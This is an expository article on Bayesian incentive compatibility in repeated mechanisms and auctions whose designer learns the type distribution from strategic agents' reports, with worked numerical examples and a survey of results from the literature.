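# Bayesian incentive compatibility in repeated mechanisms that learn the type distribution from reports

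## What a mechanism is and why its designer needs the distribution of types

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. For example, an auctioneer wants the highest price for a painting, and a town wants to build a bridge only if its residents together value it at more than it costs. In both cases the designer doesn't know how much people value the painting or the bridge, and they may gain by misreporting it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, the field began with Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility,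 the requirement that sending honest messages be in each participant's own interest.

Much of the theory that followed assumes that the designer knows how private information is distributed in the population, though not what any one person's information is. An internet platform that auctions advertising space usually does not know this at the start. It estimates the distribution from past bids, which come from the same companies whose future prices depend on the estimate, so it is no longer obvious that honest bidding is in their interest.

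### One item, two bidders

A seller offers one indivisible item to two bidders. Bidder 1's type, v₁, is the most she would pay for the item, a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. Bidder 2's type is v₂. Both types come independently from a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that a type is at most x. Each bidder sends the seller a report, r₁ or r₂, which may differ from her true type.

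The mechanism consists of an allocation rule and a payment rule for each bidder, which the seller announces before anyone reports. Bidder 1's allocation rule q₁(r₁, r₂) gives the probability that she gets the item, and her payment rule p₁(r₁, r₂) gives what she pays. Her payoff is v₁q₁(r₁, r₂) − p₁(r₁, r₂), the expected value of what she gets minus what she pays.

The strictest common version of honesty is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Truth must be best whatever the other bidder reports:

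v₁q₁(v₁, r₂) − p₁(v₁, r₂) ≥ v₁q₁(r₁, r₂) − p₁(r₁, r₂), for every v₁, r₁ and r₂.

Bayesian incentive compatibility, BIC for short, asks for less. Truth must be best on average, when the other bidder is truthful and her type comes from F:

E[v₁q₁(v₁, v₂) − p₁(v₁, v₂)] ≥ E[v₁q₁(r₁, v₂) − p₁(r₁, v₂)], for every v₁ and r₁, with v₂ drawn from F.

The same must hold for bidder 2. Only the second condition depends on F, through the expectation E, and this dependence causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

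A third notion, Nash incentive compatibility, lies between the Bayesian and dominant-strategy conditions. It requires truth to be each bidder's best report for every realisation of the types, provided the others are truthful. In a single round where each bidder's value depends only on her own type, it is equivalent to the dominant-strategy condition, because truthful rivals could report any types. The two conditions differ when the game repeats and rivals can react to what they have seen.

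Designers accept the weaker Bayesian condition because more mechanisms satisfy it. For problems like the town's bridge, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that make honesty a dominant strategy, but those payments generally do not add up to the cost of the bridge. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the payments can add up to the cost if honesty only has to be best on average.

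### The revelation principle when F is known

Most real mechanisms do not ask for types. In a Dutch auction, for example, the price falls until somebody stops the clock. The designer still does not have to search through every possible game, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, one that asks participants for their types, in which reporting truthfully is an equilibrium and the outcomes are the same.

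The proof constructs a new mechanism from the original game and its equilibrium. The designer asks every bidder for her type, plays that type's equilibrium strategy on her behalf, and carries out the result. If a bidder misreports, the designer plays another type's strategy for her. She could have played that strategy herself in the original game, and in equilibrium she would not have gained by it. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, used this argument to find the auction that earns a seller the most, because it let him search only over pairs of rules like q and p that satisfy a list of inequalities.

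The revelation principle has limits even when the designer knows F. It guarantees that truthful reporting is one equilibrium but does not rule out worse ones, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out. Over many rounds, it also assumes that the designer can commit to later rules in advance, as Pavan makes explicit in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*. For a designer who does not know F, the most important limit is that she must know a bidder's equilibrium strategy to play it on the bidder's behalf, and that strategy depends on F.

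### The half-price rule

The first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, illustrates this dependence. Suppose there are two bidders, both values are uniform on [0,1], and bidder 2 bids half her value v₂. If bidder 1 bids b, up to 1/2, she wins when v₂ is below 2b, which has probability 2b. If her value is v, her expected payoff is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their values. Shah, in *CSC304 Lecture 11*, slides from a University of Toronto course, asks which truthful auction the revelation principle produces from this one. In that auction, the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half her report.

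In an auction where the higher of two reports wins and the winner pays half her report, truthful reporting is optimal if the other bidder is truthful and her value is uniform on [0, 1]. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2 if she wins, so her expected payoff is r(v − r/2). Its slope in r is v − r, which is positive below v and negative above it, so she does best by reporting v, which gives her an expected payoff of v²/2.

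If the rule stays the same but the distribution of values is F(x) = x², high values are more common and the median is about 0.71. A report of r wins with probability r², so the expected payoff is r²(v − r/2). Setting the slope 2vr − 3r²/2 to zero gives r = 4v/3. A bidder with value 0.6 does best to report 0.8. She wins with probability 0.64, pays 0.4 if she wins, and has an expected payoff of 0.128, compared with 0.108 from reporting honestly. The gain is 18.5 per cent for every value up to 3/4. Above that, the best report is 1, the highest possible, and the gain falls to zero as v approaches 1.

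A bidder with value v who reports slightly more than v wins more often, and each extra win is worth v/2 to her, but she also pays a higher price every time she wins. With uniform values, the two effects cancel. With F(x) = x², the extra chance of winning is worth exactly twice the extra cost, so she gains by overreporting. If low values are common, say F(x) = √x, she does best by underreporting her value as 2v/3, which raises her expected payoff by about 9 per cent.

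Charging the winner two thirds of her report restores honest reporting when F(x) = x². The fraction is also two thirds with three uniform bidders, because the higher of two uniform rivals' values has the distribution function x². *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* gives the general formula for the first-price auction with n uniform bidders: each bids (n−1)/n of her value. A seller who knew F but miscounted the bidders would therefore also charge the wrong fraction.

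Feffer and Tokarski (2026) point out in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* that a seller can run a first-price auction without adjusting its rules to F, whereas the truthful version needs a different payment rule for each F. A designer who does not know F therefore does not know which truthful mechanism to run. One response is to run the first-price auction and let bidders who know F work out their own bids. This is a serious option because, according to *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021), a designer who does not know the distribution can do worse by considering only truthful mechanisms. But it requires the bidders to know F.

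The other response is to estimate F, and even a rough estimate limits the gain from lying. Suppose the estimated distribution function is within δ of the true one everywhere, and the payment rule is exactly BIC for the estimate. With values in [0,1], the error changes the expected payoff of any report by at most δ, so no lie can gain more than 2δ in a single round. *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) gives a much more general result of this kind, for many bidders and many items. With high probability, an approximately BIC auction with nearly optimal revenue can be found from a number of samples that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. The guarantee assumes that the samples are honest draws from F, so it would not apply if they were reports by people with a stake in the result.

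### Where F matters only for revenue

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest report. Suppose the other bidder reports r₂. Bidder 1 then pays r₂ if she wins, whatever she reports. If r₂ is below her value v₁, she wants to win at that price, and a truthful report wins. If r₂ is above v₁, she would lose money by winning, and a truthful report loses. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, and the argument does not depend on F.

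A seller doesn't need to know F to get the item to the bidder who values it most, but does need it to maximize revenue. Revenue can be raised by setting a reserve price, a minimum below which the item stays unsold, and the best reserve depends on F. With one bidder, a price of s sells with probability 1 − F(s) and earns s(1 − F(s)) on average. For values uniform on [0, 1], this is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2, earning 1/4. Myerson proved that the best reserve stays at 1/2 for any number of bidders with values from this distribution. With two bidders, the reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time.

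If F(x) = x², the best reserve is 1/√3, about 0.58. With one bidder, a seller who wrongly kept the reserve at 1/2 would earn 0.375 instead of 0.385, but nobody would have any reason to lie. Myerson observed that, more generally, his optimal auction stays truthful even if the seller has the densities wrong, except when bidders would revise their own valuations on learning what others know.

A designer can sometimes choose rules under which a wrong estimate of the type distribution F reduces revenue but gives bidders no reason to misreport their types. The unknown distribution is then a purely statistical problem if there is only one round or bidders never return, but not necessarily if they do return. In the purely statistical case, the designer can run a second-price auction, collect the bids, estimate F and set the reserve price.

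### The same game, T times

*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) describes both eBay and large advertising exchanges. eBay runs many auctions for similar items, but a typical buyer takes part in a few at most and has little reason to think beyond the current one. On large advertising exchanges, a small number of intermediaries buy on behalf of advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times. If one of them bids below its value, it changes the distribution of bids the seller observes, and therefore the reserve price the seller will set next.

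In the repeated problem, the designer runs T rounds without knowing the type distribution F. At the start of each round, the designer picks a rule using the reports from earlier rounds. The agents see the rule and report, the rule determines the outcome, and the designer adds the reports to the data. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, stress that the whole process may not be truthful even if every available rule is truthful in a single round.

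One buyer returns every round with a new value drawn uniformly from [0,1], and the seller has plenty of copies to sell. For the first L rounds the price is 1/2, and the buyer gets a copy if she reports at least 1/2. The seller then computes the price that would earn the most against the reports so far and charges it for the remaining M rounds. L is large enough that sampling error is negligible. An honest buyer faces a price of 1/2 throughout and expects a surplus of 1/8 per round.

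Suppose instead that she halves every report during the first phase. She never gets a copy, so she loses an expected 1/8 per round. But her reports now look uniform on [0, 1/2], so the best price against them is 1/4, and at that price she expects to gain 9/32 per round, which is 5/32 more than if she had reported truthfully. With L learning rounds and M later rounds, the lie is profitable if M is more than 0.8 times L. A buyer who cares little about later rounds would not lie this way, and buyers' patience limits what any learning mechanism can guarantee.

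The buyer can do the seller more harm by reporting honestly when her value is at least 1/2 and reporting 0.26 whenever it is lower. This loses her nothing in the first phase, since she would not have bought a copy at 1/2 in those rounds anyway. From her reports, the seller concludes that a price of 0.26 would have sold a copy every round, earning 0.26 a round instead of the 0.25 earned at the old price, and cuts the price to 0.26. Posted prices make truthful reporting optimal in a single round, but many lies are equally good, and a buyer who cares about later rounds can choose one that lowers future prices. Most of this buyer's false reports are overstatements, because they replace values below 0.26.

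What this costs the seller is the regret, the shortfall from a stated benchmark over the whole horizon. For revenue,

Regret(T) = T × (expected revenue per round of the best rule for F) − (total expected revenue over the T rounds).

Huh and Kandasamy do not assume that types come from a distribution, and they use a different benchmark: the best single mechanism in their class, chosen with hindsight. Designers usually look at how regret, the total loss relative to the benchmark, grows with the number of rounds T. If regret grows like √T, the total over 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100, or about 0.01 a round, and this average keeps falling as T rises. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not fall, and the designer keeps doing worse than someone who knew F from the start.

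If the buyer is honest, the seller in the example has almost no regret, because 1/2 is the right price. The halving buyer causes a regret of L/4 + M/16, and the free lie causes a regret of about 0.058 per round after the first phase. If L is a fixed share of T, both regrets grow in proportion to T, and collecting more reports of the same sort does not help. The seller also has trouble detecting the loss, because a price of 1/4 is exactly optimal for the halved reports and the regret measured against them is zero. A regret bound therefore has to refer to true types, which only the agents observe, and it holds only if the rules keep the reports honest.

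## Stating exactly what truthful reporting must mean over many rounds

An agent in a one-round mechanism lies by reporting a single false number, but over T rounds she can plan her lies and revise the plan as she sees how the designer and the other agents respond. What it means for honest reporting to be optimal therefore depends on what the agents can see and how much they care about later rounds.

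### Histories, rules and strategies

In round t, agent i learns her type vᵢₜ, a new draw from F, and sends a report rᵢₜ. The public history hₜ holds the reports, allocations and payments of the first t − 1 rounds, together with the rules the designer used. The mechanism has one rule Mₜ per round, which maps hₜ and the current reports to allocations and payments. The designer announces all the rules at the start and commits to them. Everyone therefore knows from the start how the price in round 50 will depend on the reports in the previous 49 rounds, though not what that price will be.

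Agent i's private history adds her own past types to hₜ. Her strategy σᵢ specifies a report for every round, every type and every private history she might have by then. Truth-telling is the strategy that always sets rᵢₜ = vᵢₜ. Halving every report until the price falls is another. Her total payoff is

Uᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹(vᵢₜqᵢₜ − pᵢₜ),

where qᵢₜ is the probability that she gets the item in round t, pᵢₜ is her payment, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's.

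Researchers differ on what the history contains. In *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents*, Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022) study how to divide a stream of items among agents without payments, and their history consists of past reports and past allocation rules. Huh and Kandasamy allow every agent to see everything, including the other agents' true types in earlier rounds. An agent who sees more has more strategies to choose from, so a guarantee that holds for her is stronger. Huh and Kandasamy point out that some earlier guarantees for repeated auctions hold only if bidders cannot observe one another's past bids, so a platform that publishes its bids cannot rely on them.

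### What a report does now and what it does later

When an agent chooses a report r in round t, she cares about the sum of two terms:

An agent's expected total payoff from reporting r in round t is (her expected payoff this round from r under Mₜ) + γ × (her expected payoff from round t + 1 onwards, given that r is in the history).

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) calls a lie's effects on these two terms its direct and indirect impact. If Mₜ is truthful in a single round, r = vᵢₜ maximises the first term, but this places no restriction on the second. Truthful reporting is optimal over the horizon only if every lie reduces current utility by at least as much as it raises future utility.

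Posted prices fail this test because many lies, like the reports of 0.26 in the earlier example, don't reduce the bidder's payoff. In a second-price auction, lying does reduce her expected payoff, but small lies reduce it very little. Suppose the rival's report is uniform on [0,1] and a bidder with value v reports v − d. She loses only the auctions in which the rival's report falls between v − d and v, so her expected loss is d²/2. Suppose also that her lower report reduces future reserve prices by an amount worth cd to her. Her net gain is cd − d²/2, which is positive for every d below 2c and largest at d = c, so she does best to report c less than her value, however small c is.

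The same thing happens with any smooth one-round rule. Near the truth, the loss from a lie in the current round grows with the square of the lie's size, while its effect on later rounds usually grows in proportion to its size. To get exact honesty, a designer has to remove the later effect completely or make even the smallest lie reduce the liar's payoff by a fixed amount. Huh and Kandasamy do the second, which is one reason they assume that types come from a discrete list.

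### BIC for the total payoff, exact and approximate

The natural extension of BIC applies the one-round definition to the whole game. Truth-telling must satisfy

E[Uᵢ(truth, truth)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(σᵢ, truth)], for every agent i and every strategy σᵢ,

where the second entry is what the other agents do, and E averages over everybody's types in all rounds and over any random choices in the mechanism. An agent may compare truth-telling with any plan at all, including plans that respond to what she has seen.

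Yin and colleagues use a weaker requirement, which compares a run in which everybody is truthful with one in which only agent i lies. For every way of lying, the mechanism must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, agent i's total payoff when she lies exceeds her total payoff in the truthful run by at most ε. Such a mechanism is approximately BIC with gain bound ε.

Their definition bounds an agent's realized gain from lying with high probability, whereas BIC bounds her expected gain. To convert the first bound into the second, suppose types lie in [0,1], there are no payments and all T rounds count equally. If the bound ε fails with probability δ, a liar can still gain at most T, so her expected gain is at most ε + δT. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the δT term allows an expected gain of up to 100. Setting δ = 1/T reduces that term to 1.

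The bound ε also applies to an agent's total gain from lying over all rounds, and it may grow with T. For the mechanism of Yin and colleagues, it grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The gain per round shrinks towards zero, but an agent who looks for the best lie may still find one with a worthwhile total gain. The mechanism's regret bound assumes that no agent tells such a lie, which is reasonable if finding one is difficult, but less so for a large bidder with its own analysts.

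An agent's small gain from lying can come with a larger loss for someone else, so a limit on ε does not by itself limit the harm. Yin and colleagues describe two agents with uniform values who must each receive half of T items, without payments. If both are honest and the higher report wins, each expects a total of T/3. If agent 1 instead reports 1 whenever her value is above one half and 0 otherwise, she gets exactly the items she values above one half and expects 3T/8, a gain of T/24. Agent 2 loses T/12, twice what agent 1 gains, and total welfare falls from 2T/3 to 5T/8.

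### Honesty after a lie, and honesty for every sequence of types

BIC requires honesty to be each agent's best plan at the start of the game, assuming that everybody else is truthful throughout. It doesn't require honesty to be the best continuation after somebody has lied. An agent who has underreported for a hundred rounds may do best to keep underreporting, or to overreport for a while so that her record looks normal. If agents make mistakes or experiment, a designer will want honesty to remain optimal afterwards.

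Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to be a best response after every history, given beliefs consistent with what she has seen. Truth-telling can be such an equilibrium, and a designer who knows F can check it one report at a time. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) explains that if no agent gains from a single lie, whatever state the game is in, then by backward induction no agent gains from lying in several rounds. Honesty is best in the last round, so it is best in the round before, and so on back to the first.

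Papers do not always mean the same thing by "perfect Bayesian equilibrium". Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, require that no agent can gain by deviating after any history. The formal definition in Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet compares only total payoffs from round 1, which is the condition for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Anyone relying on a theorem about perfect Bayesian equilibrium should check which inequality it proves.

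Nash incentive compatibility also strengthens BIC, by removing the average over types. In Huh and Kandasamy's version for many rounds, each agent has a fixed sequence of types and knows the whole sequence in advance. Truth-telling must still maximise her expected total payoff when the others are truthful, with the expectation taken only over the mechanism's own lotteries. If honesty is best for every sequence, it is also best on average, so the condition implies BIC for every F.

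Requiring truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy over the whole game is usually too strong. Suppose two bidders with uniform values on [0, 1] meet in a second-price auction every round, the seller learns nothing, and all reports are public. Bidder 2 reports truthfully unless bidder 1 reports more than 1/2 in round 1, in which case bidder 2 reports 1 in every later round. Bidder 1 has a value of 0.6 in round 1. She earns 0.18 in expectation that round if she reports truthfully and 0.175 if she reports 1/2. In each later round, she earns 1/6 in expectation against a truthful rival and nothing against a rival who always reports 1, so she does better by lying in round 1. Even a plain repetition of the second-price auction is therefore not dominant-strategy truthful over the horizon. It is still Nash incentive compatible, because truthful rivals never react to the past.

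### Equilibria that are only close to truthful

A designer can also settle for an equilibrium in which reports are close to types instead of exactly truthful. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet look for an equilibrium in which, in a number of rounds proportional to T, every report is within some margin of the true type, and this margin shrinks like a power of T. This fits the calculation for the second-price auction, where the bidder did best by misreporting her type by c, her influence on later rounds. If the mechanism makes c small, she still lies, but only slightly.

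In their simpler mechanism, which updates its rule rarely, misreports are on the order of T^(−1/3) in all but on the order of nT^(2/3) rounds. With a million rounds and five agents, ignoring constants and logarithms, misreports are about 0.01 in all but 50,000 rounds (5 per cent).

Neither this requirement nor approximate BIC implies the other. Approximate BIC limits how much an agent can gain by lying, but not how large a profitable lie can be. Under the half-price rule with F(x) = x², a bidder with value 0.6 gains only 0.02 by lying, but her best report is 0.8. A near-truthful equilibrium limits the size of the lies agents tell, and each agent's report is exactly her best response.

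The two guarantees also differ in what agents need to know. If no lie gains an agent more than ε under any F, she can report her type without knowing F. To play a near-truthful equilibrium, she has to work out how far to shade her report, which generally depends on F, the other agents' strategies and how the mechanism learns. Theorems about near-truthful equilibria often prove only that a good equilibrium exists, and other equilibria may be worse. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet bound regret in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a simple mechanism that audits winners at a fixed rate. For a version that needs far fewer audits, they show only that one equilibrium has low regret.

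### When everybody shares a prior over F

Every requirement that averages over types depends on someone's beliefs about F. The most traditional assumption is that the designer and the agents start with the same prior over possible distributions. Suppose they all think that F is equally likely to be uniform on [0,1] or F(x) = x². A bidder's own value is then evidence about her rival's. High values are more common under x², so a bidder with value 0.9 thinks that F is x² with probability 64 per cent, while a bidder with value 0.1 puts that probability at 17 per cent.

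If the designer has a prior over the candidate type distributions, the types in all rounds have a single joint distribution that the designer knows. The revelation principle therefore still applies, although the calculations are harder. The weakness is that truthful reporting has to be optimal only on average over the candidate distributions, so the guarantee does not cover a bidder who knows which one is correct.

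Agents may also start with different priors, as in Tao and Xu's (2026) *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, where players do not know the type distribution and update their beliefs about its parameters after every round. In one of their models, each player averages the candidate distributions, weighted by her current beliefs, and best-responds to the result. The equilibria converge to the one that players would reach if they knew the true distribution, and Tao and Xu prove how fast. However, their players care only about the current round, and everyone's true types become public after it whatever anyone does, so nobody has a reason to mislead. The result is useful for a designer who worries that agents do not know F, provided that she already has a way to get honest data.

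### When the agents know F and the designer does not

Much of the recent work assumes that the agents know the type distribution and the designer does not. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet justify this by arguing that a Bayesian equilibrium requires agents to have beliefs, and that participants in a market often know more about one another than the platform does.

Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, raises a difficulty with assuming that the agents know the type distribution F. The designer could then ask them for F, cross-check their answers and run the best mechanism for the distribution they report. Economists have constructed such mechanisms, including one that gives an uninformed seller the revenue-maximising auction. Hartline treats their success in the model as evidence against it, since few people would expect them to work in practice. A result in this setting therefore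 depends partly on which questions the designer is allowed to ask.

If the designer asks agents only for their types, one mechanism has to work for every type distribution F. The revelation principle does not provide such a mechanism, because the truthful mechanism it produces depends on F.

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet illustrate this with two agents and no payments. One agent always values the item at 1/3 and the other at 2/3, but the planner doesn't know which is which. If she did, she could give the item to the right agent without asking for reports, which is trivially truthful and efficient. No single mechanism is truthful and efficient in both possible arrangements. If both agents report 2/3, one of them must get the item with probability at least 1/2. If that agent's true value is 1/3, she can claim 2/3 and expect at least 1/6, whereas an honest report would get her nothing.

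### BIC for every F

Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, showed that a mechanism is BIC under every prior if and only if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. A report that is best against every rival type is also best on average, so dominance implies BIC. Hartline gives a one-line proof of the converse. For any pair of types, say 0.3 for bidder 1 and 0.7 for bidder 2, there is a prior that puts probability 1 on that pair. Under this prior, the average in the definition of BIC has only one term, so truth must be best for bidder 1 at 0.3 against a report of 0.7. The same argument applies to every other pair.

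Approximate BIC has the same problem. If no lie gains more than ε on average under every prior, the same argument shows that no lie gains more than ε against any particular rival type. Over many rounds, the argument applies to whole sequences of types, so BIC under every prior over sequences is equivalent to Nash incentive compatibility. It does not make truthful reporting a dominant strategy in the repeated game, because the prior covers only the rivals' types, and the rivals are still assumed to report them truthfully.

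Ledyard's result implies that, in standard models of exchange, no mechanism that lets people keep what they have can be both efficient and BIC for every prior. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris showed that letting outcomes depend on agents' beliefs as well as their types does not help if the designer has a single target outcome for each set of types or can use payments without restriction. It can help if payments have to balance.

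### What a restriction on F buys

The proof needs priors that put all their weight on one unequal pair of types. A designer who can rule these out may have more rules to choose from. Suppose she knows that F is uniform on [0, h] but doesn't know h. Under the half-price rule, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r/h and has expected payoff (r/h)(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v whatever h is. The rule is therefore BIC for every h, and the designer does not need to estimate h. But it is still far from dominant-strategy truthful, since a bidder with value 0.9 who knew that her rival had reported 0.2 would report 0.21.

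A more common restriction is that all agents draw their types independently from the same F, which can be any distribution. With two agents, BIC for every F still implies that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. If F puts almost all its weight on 0.7 and a tiny amount on 0.3, a bidder with value 0.3 faces a rival who almost certainly has value 0.7, and the one-line proof applies as before. With more than two agents, the implication does not hold in general, as *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (2018) notes.

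To see where the room comes from, give bidder 1 two rivals whose types are either a or b, with probabilities x and 1 − x. Let g(a,b) be the amount by which honesty beats some particular lie when one rival has each type, and define g(a,a) and g(b,b) in the same way. BIC for every x requires

x²g(a,a) + 2x(1 − x)g(a,b) + (1 − x)²g(b,b) ≥ 0.

Any type distribution x that makes a mixed pair of rivals possible also makes a matched pair possible. If truthful reporting gains 0.04 over lying against two rivals of type a and 0.01 against two of type b, it can lose as much as 0.02 against a mixed pair and the inequality still holds for every x. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility would not allow any loss.

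Identical distributions also help the designer detect lies, because each agent's reports should look like everybody else's. Yin and colleagues rely on this comparison. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet allow each agent a different distribution, which rules out the comparison, so they use audits instead.

The other way to gain flexibility is to allow mechanisms that are not truthful and make use of the agents' knowledge of F. Hartline describes a seller who has one honest sample s from the buyer's distribution. Before seeing s, the buyer must decide whether to buy at a price of 0.824 × s. She accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the mean of F, which she knows and the seller does not. Her threshold therefore adjusts to F, although the rule never changes. For a broad family of distributions that includes the uniform and the exponential, this mechanism earns at least 77.2 per cent of the revenue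 that a seller who knew F could get. The best truthful mechanism guarantees no more than 64.8 per cent.

### When nobody assumes a distribution

A designer can drop the type distribution F and allow any sequence of types. BIC is then undefined, and she needs Nash incentive compatibility or, in a single round, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

A designer with a good estimate of F may still have reason to impose these stronger conditions. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, consider a seller who trusts her estimate of how values are distributed, perhaps based on data from past auctions, but has no data on what bidders believe about one another. A dominant-strategy mechanism gives her the same expected revenue whatever they believe. A Bayesian mechanism can earn more if their beliefs are as she assumed, and much less if they are not.

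Chung and Ely show that under a regularity condition like Myerson's, there is a pattern of beliefs at which no mechanism earns more than the best dominant-strategy one. A seller who prepares for the worst case can therefore do no better than to use that mechanism. They also give an example where the condition fails and a seller who maximises expected revenue would never choose a dominant-strategy mechanism, whatever she thinks the bidders believe.

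## When each agent takes part once: whether the efficient rule can be made truthful

The buyer who halved her reports gained from lying because she came back and paid the lower price. An agent who takes part in only one round cannot earn a better price later by lying. But a designer who learns F from such agents can still face an incentive problem as well as a statistical one if she is allocating something she cannot take back and the agents arrive one after another. An agent's report then changes what the designer expects from later arrivals, which can hurt the agent in the same round.

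Gershkov and Moldovanu (2008), in *Learning About The Future and Dynamic Efficiency*, give the example of a regulator who must decide whether to assign a block of radio spectrum to a new technology or hold it for a better one. The regulator judges future technologies partly by the current one. A firm that reveals an excellent technology may therefore convince the regulator that an even better one is coming, and lose the spectrum.

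### One object and two arrivals

In the simplest case, the designer has one object. Agent 1 is present only in period 1 and agent 2 only in period 2, and each must settle any payment while present. The designer wants to maximize total welfare but must decide whether to give agent 1 the object before agent 2 arrives.

Suppose first that the designer knows F is uniform on [0,2]. Agent 2's expected value is 1, so agent 1 should get the object if v₁ is at least 1. Posting a price of 1 in period 1 and 0 in period 2 achieves this, and neither agent has a reason to lie.

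Now suppose the designer thinks F is equally likely to be uniform on [0,1] or on [1,2]. Each value on its own is still uniform on [0,2], but the first one now reveals which distribution is correct. Agent 2's expected value is 0.5 if v₁ is below 1 and 1.5 if v₁ is above 1. Under the efficient rule, agent 1 therefore gets the object if her value lies in [0.5, 1] or in [1.5, 2], so she gets it with a value of 0.9 but not with a value of 1.1.

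No payment made in period 1 can make this rule truthful. Any two reports that win the object must cost the same, because otherwise agent 1 would always make the cheaper one, and the same goes for any two reports that lose. The price of winning, P, is the difference between these two payments, including any lump sums. Agent 1 must be willing to win if her value is 0.9, so P must be at most 0.9, but she must prefer to lose if her value is 1.1, so P must also be at least 1.1.

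More generally, if one type is willing to pay a price, every higher type is too. With immediate payments, agent 1's chance of winning under a truthful rule therefore cannot fall as her value rises.

In this example, if F is uniform on [0,1], the efficient rule gives the object to agent 1 half the time, when his value averages 0.75, and otherwise to agent 2, whose value averages 0.5, so expected welfare is 0.625. If F is uniform on [1,2], expected welfare is 1.625. First-best welfare, which the designer could reach if she observed the types, is the average of the two, 1.125.

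The best truthful rule with immediate payments uses a single cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 is efficient for the lower distribution, but under the higher one it always gives the object to agent 1, which is worth 1.5 on average. Expected welfare is 1.0625, and a cutoff of 1.5 gives the same welfare. Lotteries do no better, because any rule under which the chance of winning rises with the type is an average of cutoff rules. Ignoring the report and always serving agent 1 would give 1. Using the reports efficiently could add 0.125 to this, but the best truthful rule adds only half of that. The price of 1, which was efficient when F was known to be uniform on [0,2], does no better here than ignoring the report.

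A rule that rejects a good offer and accepts a worse one is harmless if the people making the offers are not strategic. A shopper who does not know how prices are distributed may sensibly turn down a low price because it suggests that prices are even lower elsewhere, and accept a higher one that suggests the opposite. Michael Rothschild found conditions in 1974 under which this does not happen, but in his model the reversal affected only the shopper's search, since the shops did not respond to it. Gershkov and Moldovanu's agents do respond, so the same reversal prevents the efficient rule from being made truthful.

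### When learning leaves the efficient rule truthful

Their general model has n agents, who arrive one per period, and n objects of known quality. An agent of type v gets a payoff of wv from an object of quality w, and an object of quality 0 stands for getting nothing. The designer assigns an object to each agent on arrival and cannot change the assignment later.

Cyrus Derman, Gerald Lieberman and Sheldon Ross derived the efficient rule in 1972 for a designer who knows F. The rule divides the possible types into intervals, one for each remaining object, and gives better objects to higher intervals. The cutoffs between intervals do not depend on the objects' qualities. Each cutoff equals the expected type of the agent who would receive the better of the two objects it separates if the current agent left without taking anything.

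With three agents and F uniform on [0,1], for example, the first arrival gets the worst object if her type is below 0.375, the best if it is above 0.625, and the middle one otherwise. This rule is truthful if the price of each step up in quality is the increase in quality times the type on the boundary. If the qualities are 1, 2 and 4, the worst object is free, the middle one costs 0.375, and the best costs 0.375 + 2 × 0.625 = 1.625. An agent of type 0.625 is indifferent between the middle object and the best one.

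If the designer doesn't know F, the efficient rule has the same form, as Christian Albright showed in 1977, but the cutoffs depend on her current beliefs, which she has already updated on the report of the agent she is serving. Gershkov and Moldovanu prove that immediate payments can make the efficient rule truthful if and only if, after every history and for every object, the types that should get that object form a single interval. In the two-period example, the types that should get the object form two intervals, so immediate payments can't make the efficient rule truthful.

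They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check, which is that c(v) rises less than one for one with v. Then v − c(v) is increasing and crosses zero only once, at some type v*, so a type is above its own cutoff exactly when it is above v*. The designer can announce v* as a fixed cutoff and charge for it as if she knew F. She still learns from the agent's report, but she uses what she learns only for later agents. The condition fails in the example because c(v) jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at v = 1, so agent 1's value rises above the cutoff twice.

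Gershkov and Moldovanu name two families of beliefs that satisfy the interval condition. In one, types are uniform on [0, W], and the designer's prior for the unknown upper limit W is a Pareto distribution, whose density falls as a power of W above some minimum R. The tail parameter α, which sets how fast the density falls, must be greater than 1. With one object and two agents, the expected value of agent 2 after agent 1 reports v is (α + 1)/(2α) times the larger of v and R. This forecast is flat up to R and then rises with slope (α + 1)/(2α), which is below one exactly when α exceeds 1. With α = 2 and R = 1, the forecast is 0.75 after any report up to 1. After a report of 2 it is 1.5, still below agent 1's value. The designer can offer agent 1 the object at a price of 0.75.

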